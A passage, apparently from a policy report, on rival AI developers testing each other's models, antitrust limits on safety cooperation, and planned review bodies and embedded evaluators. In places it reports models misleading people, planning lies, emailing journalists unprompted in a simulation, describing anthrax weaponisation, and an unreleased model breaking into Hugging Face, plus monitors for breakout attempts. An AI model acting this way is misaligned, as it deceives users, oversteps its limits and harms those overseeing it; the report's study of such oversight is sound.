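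Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quoted Claude's reasoning in its report. OpenAI observed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even as it misled people. OpenAI normally tested the Claude models with reasoning turned on, while Anthropic left it off for its main audit.

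Unfamiliar tools can produce false reassurance, because a model that gets commands wrong looks less capable than it is. Alder's staff had better tools than the developer in the earlier invented example, but here the outside testers were often at a disadvantage. In a joint review, the reviewed company could reduce this problem by helping to set up the software, as long as it did not choose the tests.

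### What each company learned

Neither company reported a serious danger in its own models that it had missed. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It considered the tests of unusual behaviour, such as whistleblowing, more novel. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was managing a city's water during a drought and emailed journalists after executives tried to restore preferential supplies to luxury hotels. All the tested models occasionally did something like this, with Claude Opus 4 doing so slightly more often than the rest.

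Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results and gained new evidence about robustness and instruction following. The most specific lessons on both sides were about the tests. OpenAI's grader made errors on every model but more on Claude, so OpenAI would have had less reason to notice the problem if it had tested only its own models. Anthropic found that its software was poorly suited to models that work differently from Claude.

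The reviewers do not seem to have favoured their own company's models much. Anthropic publicly rated a competitor's model as equal to its own or better, and OpenAI ranked Claude first on one of its own tests. But the stakes were low because all the models were already on sale, so nobody had to delay a release, and by the time the reports came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could point to improvements. The companies also exchanged results before publication to prevent misunderstandings, and outsiders cannot tell whether either company softened its findings at that stage.

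Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a "small part" of Anthropic's safety testing, because the exercises take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use could reach more developers. OpenAI found its tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardised software for future rounds.

### Testing a model and reviewing a framework

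A safety framework covers much more than how a released model answers questions. The exercise could address only part of what a joint review would need to know:

| Question about a developer's framework | What the exercise could show |
|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a capability threshold? | Little, because most tests measured what a model was willing to do |
| Do the safeguards on release work? | Whether the model itself refused, but not whether the full set of filters would have stopped the request |
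| Are the developer's own tests good enough? | Some evidence, from a second team using different methods |
| Are the model's weights secure? | Nothing |
| Would the developer halt training, and who would decide? | Nothing |
| When would it use a competitor clause? | Nothing |

The distinction between willingness and ability matters most for biological weapons. Anthropic's second auditor got GPT-4.1 to describe how to weaponise anthrax, which showed that the model would answer. Applying OpenAI's "High" threshold, however, would require measuring how much further someone with basic training gets with the model than without it, and neither company did this. OpenAI mentioned its Preparedness Framework as one of the ways it tracks deception and self-preservation, but did not translate the results into the framework's levels.

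Turning down the filters also changes what a test measures. Suppose a model helps with 20 of 100 harmful requests when its filters are off, and the filters would have caught 18 of those. Testers would count 20 harmful answers, but a customer would get only two. The lower figure describes the product, while the higher one is relevant if someone steals the weights, since a thief would not have to run the filters. A review of a framework would need both figures, so testers would have to run the same requests with the filters on and again with them off.

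The exercise also excluded unreleased models. Another round with the same limit would have left out the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Disputes over access

The two companies were in a commercial dispute while they cooperated on safety. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. On 1 August, after the joint testing but before the companies published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) explains that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, in testing GPT-5, and considered this a violation of its terms of service.

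Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had connected Claude to internal tools and compared its answers with those of their own models, including on prompts about child abuse, self-harm and defamation. They then adjusted OpenAI's models where necessary. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, said that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision to revoke access disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

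Anthropic said it would keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", but The Decoder noted that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The exception is hard to apply because the same work can serve two purposes. If OpenAI sends Claude 1,000 questions about self-harm and records the responses, that is a safety test. If OpenAI then trains its own model to imitate the best responses, it is also developing a product. Without a separate agreement, the company under review decides which description fits and can withdraw access if it dislikes the reviewer's findings.

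The August reports came out despite the dispute. Around the same time, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said in an interview that such cooperation was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

### The draft agreement of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement for testing each other's models. The Information first reported the talks on 21 September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the draft agreement was to be legally binding and would give each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for safety risks and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the other's data.

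News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Mint and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* both reported that the companies were negotiating. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, added that details could change as negotiations continued. But two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons". His source was a podcast's summary of other reporting.

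The talks had probably lapsed. The Information's headline used the past tense, and its introduction placed the idea in "the recent past", before OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. The outlets that described the talks as ongoing cited The Information and offered no separate evidence for this. The evidence that the companies came close to a deal is reasonably strong, but none of these outlets reported a signed one. If the deal failed, the reason remains unknown.

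A contract could have prevented a repeat of the August 2025 dispute by giving each company a right to test that did not depend on the other's goodwill. But because it covered only commercial models, it would have kept the earlier exercise's main limitation. If the ban on keeping data extended to the models' answers, a tester would also have had to delete the evidence for its own findings, and nobody could have checked them later without repeating the test. An independent third party could hold the transcripts instead.

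Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggested some reasons a company might back out. A rival that probes a model learns where its protections fail. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), though the ban on keeping data would have made this harder. And a written warning from a competitor could be used in court against a company that released the model anyway. Because a company could avoid this legal risk by refusing to be tested, Ehsan thought cross-testing almost certainly could not stay voluntary.

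The 2025 exercise is a partial counterexample. OpenAI took part voluntarily, and Anthropic then published evidence that OpenAI's models would help plan terrorist attacks. But those models had been on sale for some time. A warning before release would put more pressure on the developer, because acting on it could mean delaying a product.

### Proposals for testing before release

In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rival AI developers test each other's models before the public could use them. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, leading Chinese developers and his own company, xAI. He argued that competitors would be much more likely to find problems than a company checking its own work. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety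 idea in months", according to Ehsan. StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* noted that the other companies had not agreed to the plan at the time.

Testing before release would remove one of the biggest limitations of the 2025 exercise, but it would be much harder to organise. Musk had in mind five American companies and three or four Chinese ones. If each company tested one model from every other, a single round would require 56 or 72 sets of tests (8 × 7 or 9 × 8). OpenAI and Anthropic needed only two, and Anthropic still found the effort substantial. Shared software or a common testing team would reduce the work.

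OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He gave no details of the work, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), so it is unclear whether it includes testing each other's models. No other pair of leading developers appears to have published a reciprocal test since the one in 2025.

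## What competition law and secrecy allow AI developers to share

A joint review of safety frameworks has to deal with both competition law and trade secrets. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on and what they may tell each other. Because it protects customers, the companies cannot waive it by consenting to an exchange. The owner of a trade secret, by contrast, may share it with anyone it trusts.

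### Automatic illegality and weighing

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", or automatically. In these cases, a plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, but not that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

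Suppose two developers agree to hold back new models for two months. Ten million subscribers would have valued the new models at an extra $5 a month, so they lose $100 million in total. The delay also lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $200 million on average. An economist might approve of the agreement, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider these figures.

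Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count the safety benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the society was assuming that competition itself was unreasonable.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the authorities don't have to prove any effect. Otherwise, they must show that it has restricted competition or is likely to. The article mentions agreements that limit "technical development".

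Any agreement can still be exempt from the European ban if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. European law is therefore formally more open to a safety defence than the American per se rule, although agreements that restrict competition by object rarely qualify for the exemption. The fair-share requirement could also be difficult to meet. If the subscribers in the example were a tenth of the people the disaster would hurt, their share of the benefit would be $20 million, far less than they lost.

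### Four acts, from the safest to the riskiest

Comparing published frameworks is safest because customers and rivals can already read them. The risk begins when one invented developer, Alder, asks the other, Rowan, how it would apply its framework to its next model, since the answer may reveal a commercial plan.

Sharing unpublished test results is riskier, and how risky depends on what they reveal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports among the safer subjects, and treats capabilities and release timing as riskier. If Rowan tells Alder about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards, each can fix the flaw and go on competing. But if Alder reveals that its unreleased model has crossed a threshold, Rowan learns that Alder is about to halt and may cancel a planned price cut.

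American courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, and worry most when there are few competitors and the data are recent and specific. Both conditions are likely in a review of leading AI developers. In Europe, sharing future commercial plans can restrict competition by object, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough to do so.

When developers agree on a common threshold, they go beyond sharing information and jointly decide part of how they will make their products. Technical standards are often lawful, but in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation,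 such as standardising the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

A common AI threshold would be easier to defend if it were a minimum that any member could exceed. The Commission's guidelines are also more favourable to voluntary standards that companies develop openly and outsiders can use on fair terms. However, a voluntary threshold gives a developer little assurance that its rivals will follow it.

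Agreeing to delay a release is the riskiest of the four, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's lawyers doubt that a court would accept any safety argument for an agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict output. They think a court would be more favorable to companies that jointly funded safety research while each set its own timetable. A developer can also decide alone to delay a model, even if it hopes others will follow.

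Customers benefit when developers are unsure what their rivals will do, because each has to keep improving its products in case another gets ahead. Sharing results reduces that uncertainty, and an agreed delay also stops each developer from choosing its own timing. Competition law is therefore in tension with the game theory, in which a developer holds back only when it is confident that its rival will too. A review can reduce this tension by checking whether each developer keeps its own promises, without asking them all to make the same ones.

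### The American authorities in 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce US competition law. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The comment period closed in May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and by September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. Neither agency appears to have published a replacement.

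The old guidelines would have given the largest developers only limited assurance. Their general safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and excluded agreements that were illegal per se. But the guidelines did show company lawyers how the agencies analysed collaborations.

The Justice Department has not publicly confirmed an investigation into the developers' safety talks. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said in April that information sharing among AI companies was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September his successor, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Woodward also co-chairs a Justice Department task force on AI announced in November. The antitrust division is represented on it, according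 to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, but the task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The case centres on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also say the companies could ask the government for safety rules or an exemption, according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*.

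Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, since the reported statements set no common pace or date. Private messages, if they exist, could be stronger evidence. The suit is still a warning to anyone setting up a joint review, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses even if the government approves of what the companies did.

### The exemption bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect some cooperation on AI risks. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six:

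- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these dangers
- weak security that could do the same, or that lets one of the four states in

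Companies could exchange information about these risks if they did so in good faith and had almost no other purpose. A company receiving information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for anything else. This permission would cover much of a joint review, including most biological and cyber test results. It would probably not cover tests of a model's ability to manipulate the public, a risk that the EU's code of practice requires frameworks to address.

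Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. An agreement to halt at a common threshold would presumably require such a notice. The text does not specify whether one notice could cover every future halt or whether each would need its own.

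The exemption would be a defence in court, so a company would have to prove its good faith after being sued. The government could also stop an arrangement likely to increase overall risk. The notices would stay secret, which would protect information about dangerous models but also prevent customers and smaller rivals from learning that the largest developers have agreed to a delay.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and boycotts among the acts that would remain illegal. The bill itself applies that list only to the exchange of information. For agreements to delay, the main protection against such abuses is the requirement that the companies have no other significant purpose.

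The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and a matching bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. An unnamed source told Bloomberg on 15 September that Congress had added the measure to the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two days later, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Given the word "sought" in the headline, the provision may already have been dropped.

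*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill in late November and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. The exemption was not law at that point. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether developers need an exemption

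Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", possibly including antitrust waivers. Three days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety, and compared their work to safety cooperation between airlines.

Amodei and Lehane were probably talking about different acts. Amodei was discussing how to slow AI development, while Lehane was defending cooperation that had already begun. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agreed with Lehane that legitimate safety work needs no antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argued that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. Neither Kanter's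 position nor Miller's implies that companies may agree to delay a release.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the best case for legislation, which is that fear of the law deters even lawful cooperation. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to detect Chinese companies copying their models but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to stop it. But the article's writers had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. And OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption.

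Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing technical information about cyber threats. Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and Congress added legal protection the following year. New guidance on AI would help developers exchange test results but leave some risk of lawsuits. It would help much less with an agreement to delay, because agencies cannot create exemptions from competition law without Congress.

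### The incumbency objection

Some opponents worry more about who would write the rules than about secrecy or prices. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, says that common safety rules protect incumbents. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

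A safety rule can exclude smaller rivals if it is expensive to follow. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, they add 0.5% to a $1 billion training budget but 10% to a $50 million one. Large developers could also choose a threshold or test that suits their own models.

Companies have misused safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic electrical conduit. Makers of steel conduit feared the competition and recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role did not shield a steel conduit maker from antitrust liability.

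Another case is closer to peer review. An employee of a company that made boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange a letter from the society implying that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A joint review body could face the same liability if one developer's employees wrote a misleading report on another's model.

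The objection is stronger against rules that apply to every developer than against thresholds that only the most capable models reach. A small company whose model cannot help anyone build a weapon can show this with a cheap test. The burden on small companies would be harder to justify if the largest developers required full testing of every model, or if customers began to treat membership of the review body as proof of safety. The body could reduce both risks by publishing its tests, letting any developer use them, and giving smaller companies a say in the thresholds.

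### Trade secrets and security

Reviewers need more than the published text to judge how a framework works in practice, and some of that extra information could do serious damage if it leaked.

| What reviewers want to know | What they must see | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests draw out everything the model can do? | Testing tools, prompts and some training methods | Rivals copy methods that took years to develop |
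| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Full answers, not just scores | Working attacks or weapon instructions spread |
| Are the weights safe from thieves? | Access logs and known weaknesses | Thieves learn how to get in |
| Would the developer halt? | Internal decisions and release plans | Rivals learn when to launch |

American and European law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer needs a confidentiality agreement before it shows reviewers its secrets. If a reviewer breaks the agreement, a court can order compensation and forbid further use, but a rival's engineers will still know what they have read. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

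Compensation is even less useful if the leak endangers the public, because no payment would undo the release of a working method for making a pathogen. For such material, reviewers could read the records on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Export rules also complicate review, because showing controlled technology to a foreign reviewer can count as an export even inside the United States. According to Just Security, the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in 2026.

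### Limiting what rivals learn

A clean team is a small group of people who are allowed to see a competitor's information but take no part in their own company's commercial decisions. Companies often use clean teams when planning a merger. Clean teams would be harder to staff in AI, because the people best able to judge a test often build models themselves. A developer would have to keep these reviewers off competing projects until the information was out of date.

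An independent intermediary avoids this problem, because no rival's employee sees the raw material. Holland & Knight notes that the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed don't require competitors to coordinate. Each developer can hire an evaluator separately, and the evaluator can publish whether the developer kept its promises. But an intermediary that carried one developer's release plans to another could become part of an illegal agreement.

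A report that combines several developers' results can still reveal information about individual developers, because there are so few of them. Suppose three developers each test a model on 50 simulated networks, and the report gives only the average number of break-ins, 10. A developer whose own model broke into four can work out that the other two total 26. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact score. The American antitrust agencies once had a safety zone for surveys of prices and wages in health care. It required at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of the data, and the data had to be over three months old. Three developers could not have met those conditions, and the agencies dropped the policy in 2023.

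Finally, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2014 the department gave such a letter to the security company CyberPoint for a system through which companies could share reports of cyberattacks. The letters often take months, which is too slow for developers that have just discovered a dangerous flaw. The delay matters less for a permanent body like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, because its founders can ask before it starts work. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter could not clear what the three companies have already done together. A letter also doesn't stop customers from suing, but to request one the founders would have to write down exactly what each developer will see.

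## Standing review bodies for AI developers

Rival AI developers do not yet have a permanent body for judging each other's safety frameworks. By December 2026 the leading companies had an industry forum, a plan for a self-regulator, a voluntary accord with the White House and agreements with outside evaluators. What each can achieve depends on who owns and pays for it, what reviewers may see, what they can publish, and what happens when they find a problem.

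### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The member companies fund it and have seats on its board. Its staff hold workshops and write technical papers. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information about threats, weaknesses in models and worrying new capabilities.

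The Forum sees only what its members choose to share. It publishes what they have in common, as in its paper on biological thresholds, which does not show which member's threshold is weakest. It has no inspectors and gives no grades, so it makes no findings that could lead to a penalty.

It is more useful for passing on warnings, for example about a new way around safeguards. Members share these warnings in confidence, so outsiders don't know how often this happens or whether anyone acts on them.

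### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need first-rate specialists and a lot of computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

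Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government to oversee their planned standards body. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

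The companies now plan to proceed without government oversight and have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not appear to have launched, although at least one news aggregator has said it has. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described only a hope of launching it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, writing four days later, still called it a plan, and the companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

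According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have made. The founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They would like the authority to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

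Most of the important questions are still open. The three companies control the project, and industry would pay for it if they follow Hassabis's proposal. A body that only wrote standards might see very little of a developer's internal work, whereas one that tested models before release would need access to them. Stan noted that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined, so a developer that failed a test might face only embarrassment, or no consequence at all if the authority kept its results private.

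The first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The authority could include them later if their models reached a threshold it sets. Some people in the industry worry that this would let the founders decide what their competitors must do to enter the market. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Even if the authority's standards were good, Meta's absence would weaken it, because competition from one capable developer outside the group can make it too hard for members to show restraint.

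The working group has considered several people for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

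Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest. METR evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would be advising the body that accredits her organisation unless she left METR. Christiano would help set standards for a company that his foundation controls. Few qualified people may be without such ties, since the same small community has produced most of the developers' safety staff and most of their critics.

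李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the authority would solve the underlying problem. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about a risk by creating a new institution.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no review body and no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to set up four layers of control:

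- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the US AI accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor must assess whether they are "operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

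Suppose that Alder, one of the two invented developers, designs its monitoring to catch 90 of every 100 attempts by a model to break out of a test, and Rowan, the other, designs its own to catch 50. Each company's auditor then stages 100 attempts. Alder's monitoring catches 85 and Rowan's catches 55. Because each company is judged against its own target, Alder fails and Rowan passes, although Alder is much safer.

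None of the four promises requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. A bad finding goes to the board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company. If the committee does nothing, the accord gives the other signatories and the government no way to respond.

On 3 December, members of a White House task force on AI met representatives of the companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026), quoting the White House, gave the following deadlines:

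| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

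The auditors are due to start a month before the companies have to adopt standards for their controls. If the planned standards authority opens in early 2027, it will also be too late to accredit the auditors before the companies hire them. A company could replace its auditor later, but it will have little reason to if the first one is easy to work with.

The task force may have little time to check on progress. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The report could provide a basis for common standards.

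The signatories also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". This is the only part of the accord in which rivals work together, and the four promises would work the same way without it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can examine a developer's unreleased models and internal records without showing them to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting such evaluators in, but on different terms.

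Six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in a limited set of categories defined beforehand, such as the three that its staff must withhold.

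Limiting Anthropic's edits to fixed categories protects METR better than giving Anthropic a general right to edit. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text and did the work unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under the new terms, to remove an embarrassing passage, Anthropic would have to show that it fell within one of the categories. But because model design is excluded, METR might notice an effect on monitoring without learning the cause if Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

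The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a standard Accenture would not meet.

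Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's rules require evaluators to be independent of the developer, which means, for example, that they may not hold its shares or receive its funding. It also reports that Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, with different levels of access and different rights to publish, and has contacted Accenture, Faculty, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Hugging Face. The funding ban may apply only to some tiers. That would explain the exception for Accenture, but it would also make it important for readers to know an evaluator's tier. Anthropic concedes that it has not settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

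OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see models saved at different stages of training, source code, data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and can question OpenAI's researchers. The table is based on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Details of its access or reports |
|---|---|---|
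| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | It sees selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments | It concentrates on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training | It looks for what the tests leave out or could do better |
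| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train | It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its discoveries |

ITPro's account does not mention who pays the four evaluators or whether OpenAI can redact their reports, so readers cannot yet compare their independence with METR's at Anthropic. Goodfire's work also includes debugging, and an evaluator that helps improve a model may find it awkward to publish a report on the model's remaining flaws.

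Under the reported terms, none of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Their role is therefore still review rather than operational integration, and their main leverage is publication. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wanted rules that make companies fix what the testers find, and a way to warn others about failed checks.

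An evaluator's candid report could, once published, become evidence in a lawsuit. California, for example, has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The risk of such a lawsuit gives a developer a good reason to fix problems early, but also a reason to limit what the evaluator sees or to negotiate broad powers to redact the report.

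Congress could reduce the developers' control over these terms. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. If it became law, a developer could no longer end the arrangement after a bad report.

### What access revealed about the Hugging Face attack

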